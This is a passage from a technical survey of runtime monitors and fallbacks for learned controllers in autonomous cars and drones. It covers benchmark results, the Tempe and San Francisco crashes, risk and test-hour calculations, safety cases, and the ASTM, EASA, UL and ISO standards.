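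The network multiplies the separate probabilities, which makes the result hard to interpret as a probability. With ten road users and eight time steps, 80 estimates of 99.9% give a product of only 92%. But the estimates are not independent, because a car that is clear of a pedestrian at one step is probably clear half a second later too. The product may still rank trajectories well. Kim and colleagues call their two main safety scores proxy measures, not formal guarantees.

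On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, the system's chosen trajectory caused a collision in 61 of 12,146 scenes, or about one in 200, the best result among the systems compared. The benchmark uses four-second scenes and omits trivial ones in which the car is stationary, so this rate cannot be converted into collisions per mile. On Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark of dangerous situations, the system completed 42.4% of routes without an infraction, compared with 35.0% for the best competitor.

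Unlike this scoring, an independent checker can reject every trajectory and trigger a fallback manoeuvre, whereas SafeDrive picks the best candidate even if all are bad. An independent checker can also use its own sensors and software, while SafeDrive's planner and scorer share an internal representation of the scene. In one SafeDrive failure, the car drove into a pedestrian stepping out of a stopped vehicle. The network did not use the slightly open door as a warning sign, so neither its planner nor its scorer predicted that the pedestrian would step out.

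Kim and colleagues also tried a plain rule that discards any trajectory overlapping another road user's predicted path. It scored 99.3 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, against 99.5 for the learned pairwise scores and 99.2 for a single learned score for the whole scene. The pairwise scores' advantage is small enough that a designer might prefer the rule, which is far easier to inspect. Both methods depend on the predictions being right. The complete network took 67 milliseconds per plan, compared with 50 for a simpler planner using the same perception system.

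### Enforcing traffic law

Other checkers repair a trajectory instead of rejecting it. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) built one, *REDriver*, to make Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, obey Chinese traffic law. They express each law as a formula about what must happen over time. For example, if a car is within two metres of the stop line at a red light and is not turning right, its speed must fall below 0.5 m/s within three seconds.

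The program calculates a robustness value that measures how far a trajectory is from breaking the law. If the value falls below a chosen threshold, the program finds the earliest point where this happens and changes whichever quantity would raise the value most. In one worked example, it takes the car's planned position six seconds ahead and moves it back 7.7 metres, away from a red light.

The repair does not change the rest of the trajectory. In that example, the position planned for eight seconds ahead is still beyond the stop line, so the car would have to cover 16.6 metres in the last two seconds, at about twice its planned speed. Sun and colleagues accept such inconsistencies because their program treats Apollo's planner as a black box. Apollo soon produces a new plan, which the program also checks, so the car never has to follow the whole repaired trajectory. Still, the method improves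 compliance without proving that the repaired trajectory is drivable.

The tests covered three junctions, each simulated 100 times per setting. The table gives the number of runs in which the vehicle complied with the traffic-light law and, in brackets, the share of trajectories that the program altered.

| Junction | Apollo alone | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 (6%) | 80 (17%) |
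| Single-direction | 18 | 95 (3%) | 35 (43%) |
| T-junction, heavy traffic | 45 | 50 (8%) | 43 (52%) |

A slightly more cautious threshold made compliance much worse, because many good trajectories have a robustness of exactly 1 and the program began to repair them unnecessarily. The program helped little at the T-junction because Apollo sometimes issued an emergency stop, which overrides any trajectory.

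At the other two junctions, Apollo often broke the law by hesitating at a green light, and Sun and colleagues' program made it drive on. A collision monitor would never make a hesitating car drive on. Doing so is safe only if the junction is actually clear, and Sun and colleagues assume that the sensor data are accurate. Their check took under 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12, so computing time is not an obstacle to using it.

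### Safe commands that ruin the journey

A car can avoid every collision and still fail, for instance by entering a closed area or running out of fuel. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) built a monitor that also predicts whether the car will still be able to finish its journey. Their simulated car had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and reach its goal within a limited budget. They deliberately corrupted the commands of a rule-based planner and ran each method 108 times.

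The mission succeeded in 44% of runs without a monitor and in 73% with the new monitor. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards also had a 44% success rate and, as expected, detected none of the mission faults, because it had no information about the mission. In a trial of 36 runs per method with a neural network in place of the rule-based planner, success rose from 28% to 75%. The gain therefore does not seem to depend on the planner, though the trial is too small to support broad conclusions about learned controllers.

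The fallback, which slowed the car and kept it in its lane, activated in all 30 unsuccessful runs. In 24 of them, the car also broke a driving-safety limit. Heavy traffic contributed to 21 of the 30 failures, and late or missing detection contributed to nine. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the fallback was the main limitation. Their monitor usually detected the problem, but slowing down in the lane did not solve it.

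### Choosing where to stop

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a driverless car should reach after a fault. Some risk usually remains in this state. The possible manoeuvres for reaching it need different parts of the car to be working.

| Manoeuvre | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking in the lane | Brakes and basic steering | A collision from behind |
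| Gentle stop in the lane | A view of the road ahead | Standing in moving traffic |
| Pulling over | A view to the side and rear, and a free place to stop | Hitting someone on the way there |
| Continuing slowly | Almost the whole driving system | The fault getting worse |
| Handing over to a person | An attentive driver | The time the driver needs to react |

A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking gently at 2 m/s² takes 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop. If there is no hard shoulder, the nearest safe place to stop may be several kilometres away. The fallback then has to drive the car for minutes, so it can hardly be much simpler than the system it replaces. If the fault has also disabled the sensors, pulling over may be impossible, and stopping in the lane may be the best remaining option.

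In their review of contingency planning, Zheng and colleagues distinguish reactive methods, which respond once a hazard is clear, from proactive ones, which keep several responses available until then. If another car might turn across a junction, a reactive planner continues as normal until it detects the turn, then brakes. A proactive planner chooses an approach from which the car can still either stop or drive through, and commits to one only when the other driver's intention becomes clear. This may mean slowing down earlier, but it makes an emergency stop less likely.

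One study found that designers mostly handle faults inside the car reactively and increasingly handle uncertainty about other road users proactively. The two approaches work well together because a proactive planner keeps the car in states it can recover from, and a reactive monitor checks that the car stays in them.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the NTSB's investigation page, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and approached her at 45 mph on a dry, lit road, with an operator in the driver's seat.

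The car's sensors detected the woman about six seconds before the impact, KQED reported from the preliminary findings. The car, travelling at 45 mph, was then about 120 metres away and could have stopped in about 30. But the software kept reclassifying her. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that with each new classification, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier movements. When it classed her as unknown, it treated her as stationary. It therefore could not detect that she was walking into the car's path.

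The software detected an imminent collision about 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 40 mph. Uber's engineers had added a feature called action suppression, which delayed emergency manoeuvres for one second in case the alarm was false. According to *Blind Spot*, the system alerted the operator after that second, with 0.2 seconds left before impact, that it had begun a controlled slowdown.

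By a rough calculation, the car would have hit the woman at about 19 mph if it had started braking at 7 m/s² within 0.2 seconds of recognising the danger. Full braking after the one-second wait, even with no further delay, would have reduced its speed only to about 37 mph.

The preliminary account, which Just Auto reported in 2018, was slightly different. The system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed, but Uber had not enabled the computer to brake in emergencies, to reduce the risk of erratic driving. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, although the system was not designed to alert her. In both accounts, Uber limited false braking by relying on a person who had almost no time to react.

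Three of the four premises for safe overriding failed in the crash: the software did not know the state of its surroundings well enough, the human fallback could not recover the situation in the time left, and the response came too late. However, action suppression was part of Uber's own driving software, so the crash does not show that an independent monitor failed. The closest thing to an independent monitor was Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* confirms was not active. IEEE Spectrum attributes this to possible interference between Volvo's radars and Uber's sensors.

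### San Francisco, 2023

The Tempe car braked too late, but a fallback can also do harm by moving the car when it should stay still. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to roughly 7 mph.

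Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars that November. According to its recall filing, the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and therefore tried to leave the traffic lane instead of remaining stationary. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions because it removes the car from moving traffic, but it was dangerous here because the software had misidentified the collision.

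The third premise failed because pulling over was not safe from this state. The failure of the first premise made this worse, because the software's estimate of the state omitted the person under the car. Keeping the car stationary after every collision would not fully solve the problem, since it might have stopped on a railway crossing. A safer rule is to move only after establishing that nobody is under or directly around the car. Cruise traced the fault to its collision-detection software and did not report that a separate trajectory monitor had failed.

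### Braking for nothing

Uber's worry about false alarms had some basis. Suppose an automated car brakes without cause at 30 m/s, and the driver 30 metres behind takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking at 6 m/s². If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², the driver needs a gap of 13.5 metres and stops in time. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the driver needs about 64 metres and hits the car at a relative speed of about 15 m/s. When a distant hazard is uncertain, a monitor should therefore start with gentle braking and use full braking only if there is no other choice.

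Manufacturers have recalled cars because they could brake unexpectedly. In October 2021, Tesla recalled almost 12,000 cars running a test version of its driving software. A communication fault between two onboard chips could trigger automatic emergency braking with nothing in the way, so the safety mechanism itself created the hazard. In 2025, Zoox issued a recall over unexpected hard braking after motorcyclists had run into the back of two of its test vehicles. That recall concerned the driving software and does not show that the Collision Avoidance System applied the brakes.

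Flooded roads and construction zones, the subjects of Waymo's 2026 recalls, pose a different problem for trajectory checkers. Deep water is not an obstacle in the usual sense, so a trajectory through it can keep a safe distance from every vehicle and pedestrian. In a construction zone, cones and temporary signs may contradict the lane markings and the map. A checker can reject a trajectory on these grounds only if it has explicit rules for such places and sensors that can recognise them. The recalls concern the behaviour of the whole vehicle, which alone does not show whether Waymo's validation layer lacked a suitable rule, failed to recognise the conditions or played no part.

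## Measuring and arguing trustworthiness

An assessor cannot determine from whole-vehicle records how much a monitor contributes, and so needs measurements of the monitor and the fallback, and an argument that connects those measurements to the vehicle's intended use.

### Trust, reliability and proof

Trustworthiness is the degree to which evidence justifies relying on a system for a stated use. Evidence that a drone can safely inspect an empty warehouse does not justify flying it over a crowd.

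Public trust is what people believe about a system, and it can be higher or lower than the evidence warrants. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been preparing a public survey on AI in aviation, with scenarios that include automated drone landings. According to Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*, the results will not decide whether EASA authorises a system, and even a popular system would still have to pass certification.

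Reliability means continuing to perform a task correctly over time. A drone can follow its route reliably for months and still hit a crane newly built in its path. Another may be safe but unreliable because its monitor lands it at every gust. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically, therefore defines its goal as "sustained safe success", which requires a system to complete its tasks while keeping the risks acceptable.

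A proof about a model shows that safety follows from certain assumptions. Engineers still have to establish that the assumptions hold for the real vehicle and that its software implements the design in the proof.

### What NASA proved about Simplex

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA described the Simplex architecture in a formal language for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, and checked their reasoning with the theorem prover PVS. The learned controller can be a black box, provided that there are limits on what it can make the vehicle do, such as a top speed.

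Let S be the safety requirement, M the condition under which the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge, and G a condition that makes it safe to hand over to the fallback. To use the general result, engineers must prove three things about their own system:

1. At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
2. While the learned controller is in charge and the monitor checks at least every τ seconds, S continues to hold, and G holds whenever M does not.
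3. From any state in which G holds, the fallback maintains S for as long as it runs.

S then always holds. This is the earlier induction in a form that a computer can check, with G describing the recoverable states.

In one of their three examples, two drones fly towards each other between tall buildings, and the fallback moves one of them sideways without slowing it. If D is the required separation, A the sideways acceleration and V the top speed of each drone, the monitor must act while the distance between them is still at least

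D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

With D = 3 metres, A = 6 m/s², V = 8 m/s and τ = 0.1 seconds, the distance is 20.6 metres. The sideways movement takes one second, and the delay adds 1.6 metres.

In another example, one drone follows another and brakes if it gets too close. While working on the proof, Slagel and colleagues found that they needed an upper limit on the time between checks, a requirement that simulation might not have revealed.

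However, the switching distance printed for this example appears to be too short. Suppose the leader flies at 2 m/s and the follower, flying at 8 m/s, can brake at 6 m/s². The gap shrinks by 3 metres while the follower slows to the leader's speed, and by another 0.6 metres if there is a 0.1-second delay before braking. The printed formula allows only 2.97 metres beyond the required separation, which is too little even without a delay. Either the paper contains a misprint or the formal model differs from the situation it describes. A theorem prover would detect neither problem, so an engineer has to compare the proved condition with the real situation and with the code on the drone. Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the difficulties of industrial deployment.

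### What an assessor should measure

Assessors need separate figures for how often hazards arise, whether the monitor detects them and whether the fallback resolves them.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Hazard rate | Dangerous situations per hour, including any the monitor does not notice |
| Missed hazards | Share of hazards in which the monitor triggers no override |
| False overrides | Overrides per hour when the learned controller would have remained safe |
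| Fallback success | Share of justified overrides after which the vehicle stays safe |
| Detection lead time | Time between the decision to override and the last moment at which the fallback could still work |
| Deadline misses | Share of checks and commands that finish late |
| Mission completion | Share of missions completed without harm |
| Time under fallback | Share of operating time with the fallback in control |

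Lead time in every hazard, not just the average lead time, should exceed the time the fallback command needs to take effect. Assessors should also record why a fallback failed. For example, SOTER's late takeovers would lower its fallback success rate, even though the monitor had decided correctly and the fix was needed in the operating system.

Missed hazards and false overrides are hard to measure from a vehicle's own records. A monitor that misses a hazard records nothing, so the assessor needs an independent account of events, for example from more accurate sensors. To classify an override as false, the assessor has to work out what the learned controller would have done next, usually by simulation.

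A low override count can mean a good controller or a monitor that misses hazards. Suppose one drone encounters a hazard every 10,000 hours and its monitor detects 99% of them. Another encounters one every 1,000 hours and its monitor detects 10%. Both record about one override per 10,000 hours, but the second drone's monitor misses 900 times as many hazards. Tests that deliberately create hazards would quickly reveal the difference.

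A rise in the number of interventions is also ambiguous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists frequent safety-filter interventions among the signs of a shrinking safety margin, but the number can also rise because engineers have made the monitor more cautious.

In *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control*, Zubyk (2026) measured monitored flight controllers' compliance with safety constraints, mission success and computing overhead. The controllers were trained by reinforcement learning and flew between waypoints in simulation, under normal conditions and with disturbances. Compliance is a success rate for the whole system, so it does not show how many hazards the monitor missed.

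The two kinds of monitor error also differ in how much harm they cause. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, note that a car that stops unnecessarily probably does less harm than one that hits a pedestrian. A single accuracy score counts both errors equally, so an assessor should weight each by the harm it causes.

### From measurements to risk

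The risk formula given earlier for missed hazards and late overrides needs two additions: other failures of the fallback, and the harm done by false overrides. With λ again the number of hazards per hour, let m be the share the monitor misses and f the share of the rest in which the fallback fails. Let φ be the number of false overrides per hour and q the probability that one causes harm. If every missed hazard and every failed fallback causes harm, the number of harmful events per hour is

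r = λ[m + (1 − m)f] + φq.

Suppose a hazard arises once every 1,000 hours, the monitor misses 1% of hazards, and the fallback fails in 2% of those the monitor detects. Suppose also that false overrides occur once every 100 hours, and one in 10,000 of them causes harm.

| Cause of harm | Calculation | Events per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | 0.001 × 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Failed fallbacks | 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.02 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
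| False overrides | 0.01 × 0.0001 | 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The monitor reduces the rate of harm from once every 1,000 hours to about once every 32,000 hours, a 32-fold improvement. Although the monitor detects 99% of hazards, the improvement is less than 100-fold because the fallback fails twice as often as the monitor misses a hazard. Even perfect detection would raise the improvement only to about 48-fold.

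False overrides matter little in this example because they rarely cause harm. If the vehicle were a car in dense traffic and one false override in 100 caused harm, false overrides would add 10⁻⁴ events per hour. The total would then be 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the improvement would be less than eightfold.

The formula also assumes that the monitor is equally likely to miss every hazard. If 5% of hazards instead come from a sensor fault that misleads both the controller and the monitor, these alone cause 5 × 10⁻⁵ harmful events per hour. The other hazards add 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ and false overrides add 0.1 × 10⁻⁵, for a total of about 7.9 × 10⁻⁵, so the improvement is only about 13-fold. An independent sensor would then help more than a better algorithm, because the total would still be 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ even if the monitor and fallback handled all other hazards perfectly.

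### How many hours a test needs

To check such an estimate, engineers could operate the vehicle and count harmful events. If the true rate is r, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the test must last until that probability falls to 5%:

T = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r.

Showing that harmful events occur at a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour would take about 300,000 hours without one, or 34 years of continuous flight by one drone. A hundred drones could fly those hours in 125 days. If one harmful event occurred, the total would have to be about 474,000 hours.

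A drone that is safe enough can also fail this test. One with a true rate of 10⁻⁶ harmful events per hour, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still have about a one in four chance of a harmful event during the 300,000 hours. The drone in the example, with a rate of 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, would have about nine harmful events on average.

Operating hours count as evidence of safety only if the software and conditions match those of the intended use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting and chance as other possible explanations for a period without recorded harm.

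Testing the monitor and the fallback separately takes far less time. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of hazards, engineers need 299 independent hazards without a miss. To show that a fallback fails in fewer than 2% of cases, they need 149 recoveries without a failure. If hazards occur once per 1,000 hours, encountering 299 of them would take 299,000 hours of normal operation, but engineers can create them in simulation or on a test site.

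Choosing hazards that represent those of real operation is difficult. If nobody thinks of the shared sensor fault, no test will include it and the calculated risk will be too low. Combining separate results also reduces confidence, as combining uncertain assumptions did earlier.

### A safety case for a monitored vehicle

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim has to be specific. For the drone in the wall example, the claim might be that this model, running this version of the software, causes fewer than one harmful collision per 100,000 flight hours at up to 8 m/s inside warehouses without people. The four premises are the main claims that support it.

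| Supporting claim | Suitable evidence | Evidence that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Errors in the estimated state stay within the margin | Comparison with a more accurate reference in the intended conditions; analysis of faults shared with the controller | Flights that used motion capture |
| 2. Real motion stays within the predicted limits | Measured accelerations across the whole operational domain, including worn parts and heavy loads | Simulations that use the monitor's own model |
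| 3. The fallback works wherever the monitor may call on it | A proof, and trials that begin at the edge of the recoverable set | Trials that begin in easy states |
| 4. The override takes effect in time | Worst-case execution times, a schedulability analysis and measured delays under overload | Average computing times |

The safety case also needs claims that the premises do not cover. The developer must show that hazards and harmful false overrides are rare enough and that the installed software matches the design in the proof. The developer must also explain what the operator will do if an assumption stops holding. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying, for each monitored assumption, the signal to check and how often, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the problem. For wind, the operator might check the estimated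 disturbance ten times a second, land within 20 seconds if it exceeds 1 m/s², and let the flight supervisor decide whether to resume.

Large aircraft have too many requirements for a single list, so Schirmer, Torens and colleagues organise monitors by tracing requirements from the whole aircraft down to its systems and components. For example, if an aircraft has to stay inside a permitted area, its navigation system needs a limit on position error, and its satellite receiver needs a minimum number of measurements per second. If the receiver's monitor raises an alarm, an engineer can see which safety claim is in doubt. In a 2026 thesis, Schirmer also linked aviation safety documents to monitors and tested monitors in real drone flights.

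The main risk with a safety case is that its writers look only for evidence that supports it. An independent assessor should therefore try to refute it, for instance by looking for a single fault that would make two of its premises fail together.

### Grading the claim

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, published in July 2026, proposes six levels for describing how strong a claim the evidence supports.

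| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim, although demonstrations may look promising |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within hard physical limits, under constant human supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills with runtime monitoring and timely human help |
| T3 | A complete task under specified conditions, including recognising when to stop or ask for help |
| T4 | Several tasks, with foreseeable failures handled without an immediate human response |
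| T5 | Continued trustworthiness as models, tasks and conditions change |

The trustworthiness level depends on capability, safety, the engineering of the whole system, the evidence, and how the operator manages the system in use. The weakest safety-critical factor limits the level, so excellent flying cannot compensate for an untested fallback. A level applies only to a particular system, task and environment. A quadrotor could earn a high level in a laboratory with motion-capture cameras but only T0 outdoors, where nobody has tested it.

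Runtime assurance is most relevant to T4, which requires a vehicle to keep its local protection if it loses a learned model. The scale is a proposal, not a certification scheme, and has no numerical thresholds. Until industry-specific standards define how much risk is acceptable, two assessors could agree on all the evidence for a drone and still disagree about its level.

### What ASTM requires

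The standard closest to the subject is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM. ASTM's committee on unmanned aircraft wrote it mainly for drones. ASTM lists it as active, and the contents list of the 2026 volume of ASTM standards, available from the Japanese Standards Association, still includes it.

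The standard describes an architecture much like Simplex, with an extra component that checks incoming data before the monitor and fallback use them. To comply, designers must, among other things:

- develop the monitor, switch, fallback and data checks to the level of rigour that the aircraft's safety assessment demands;
- quantify all delays from sensor input to the end of the recovery;
- determine where both the monitor and the fallback work, and use the system only there;
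- ensure that the fallback receives only checked data and has a command ready when the monitor selects it;
- detect and handle failures of the safety components themselves.

These requirements correspond closely to the four premises. ASTM defines the region in which the system may operate as the states covered by at least one monitor and at least one fallback. If a drone's monitor works up to 10 m/s but its fallback only up to 8 m/s, the limit is 8 m/s. Designers should calculate this region separately for each hazard, because a monitor for low batteries and a fallback for collisions could cover the same states even though the fallback doesn't address the hazard the monitor detects.

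ASTM sets no maximum rate for missed hazards or false overrides. It recommends, but does not require, that designers specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent frequent switching. Two compliant systems could therefore differ greatly in risk, depending on the targets in their specifications.

### Where EASA's rules stand

EASA published its first proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. As of September 2026 it was not yet in force. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

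EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, says that for AI assurance, applicants need evidence that the system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. They have to define its requirements, show that its training data are representative, test its robustness, control changes and monitor its performance. The effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system.

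The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. EASA's work on reinforcement learning and on operations with little or no human intervention is at an earlier stage, in a concept paper from June 2026. The proposal would therefore not cover a drone flown by a reinforcement-learning policy without human supervision, although a monitor matters most in that case.

Applicants may also struggle to turn the general objectives into evidence. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center write in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that EASA's framework gives limited guidance on how to derive evidence about a learned component from assumptions about the whole system's operation.

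### Standards for road vehicles

UL, an American safety organisation, first published UL 4600 in 2020 and issued a third edition in 2023. The standard requires developers of autonomous vehicles to write a safety case, have it independently assessed, and track in service indicators that would show if a claim in the safety case stopped being true. The standard does not prescribe a technology or a minimum performance, so a developer may use a runtime monitor but has to justify relying on it.

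ISO 21448, published in 2022, concerns hazards that can arise when a system is working as designed, such as when a detector overlooks a glass door. It requires developers to look for situations in which the intended function is inadequate, including foreseeable misuse, and to show that the remaining risk from known and unknown situations is acceptable. This applies to the monitor as well as the learned controller, because a monitor can also miss a hazard while working as designed.

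ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, suitable training and testing data, and an argument that the component is safe enough for its role in the vehicle. NVIDIA says its inspection laboratory is accredited for both ISO documents.

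None of the three documents sets a permitted miss rate for a runtime monitor. Developers have to propose one and defend it.

### Does a monitored controller need less assurance?

Monitors are attractive in practice because they might spare developers much of the work of assuring a neural network, though engineers and regulators disagree about how much work they save.

The case for requiring less assurance of a learned controller starts with how hard it is to verify. De Niz and colleagues argue that engineers cannot verify learned algorithms at design time, so they should check the outputs during operation with small, verifiable components. Zheng and colleagues likewise want engineers to assure the system around the learned model and stop trying to make the model the trusted core of a vehicle. NASA's proof supports this view because it holds for any controller that stays within the assumed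 physical limits.

ASTM presents runtime assurance as a possible alternative to assurance at design time. The benefits it lists include using commercial components that lack conventional aviation evidence and making upgrades faster after certification. *Standard Practice for Ensuring Dependability of Software Used in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (ASTM, 2026) adds that conventional processes may demand more than the risk of a drone flight warrants.

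Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers black-box systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their decisions. The association also argues that calling a system AI does not justify less control or understanding. UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* describes learning assurance and safety risk mitigation as separate parts of EASA's framework. A monitor would belong under risk mitigation, so developers would still need evidence about how they trained and tested the network.

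EASA says that software tools aviation organisations use in their work may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. Even if this applied to learned controllers, most runtime monitors would not meet the condition, because they check whether a command is about to cause harm rather than whether it is correct.

ASTM also advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for poor design of the complex function. This is consistent with its other statements, since a controller can lack conventional certification evidence without being badly designed. But the advice is only a recommendation, and ASTM gives no test for distinguishing a badly designed controller from one that only lacks that evidence.

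The disagreement is largely about how often the four premises fail. In the risk example, the monitor and fallback together fail in 2.98% of hazards, so a controller that causes ten times as many hazards causes nearly ten times as much harm.

On the same numbers, the controller needs much less assurance when it has a monitor. If the target is 10⁻⁵ harmful events per hour, demonstrating it without a monitor would take 300,000 hours. With the monitor, the vehicle can meet the target if hazards arise no more than once every 3,300 hours, which would take about 10,000 hazard-free hours to demonstrate. If 5% of hazards come from the shared sensor fault, the limit becomes one hazard every 8,700 hours and the test takes about 26,000 hours. With or without the shared fault, engineers also have to establish the failure rates of the monitor and fallback.

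A monitor can greatly reduce how much evidence developers need about the learned controller, but they still need some. They also need to renew the evidence when they retrain the network, because the new controller may create hazards more often or bring the vehicle into states where the fallback is weaker.
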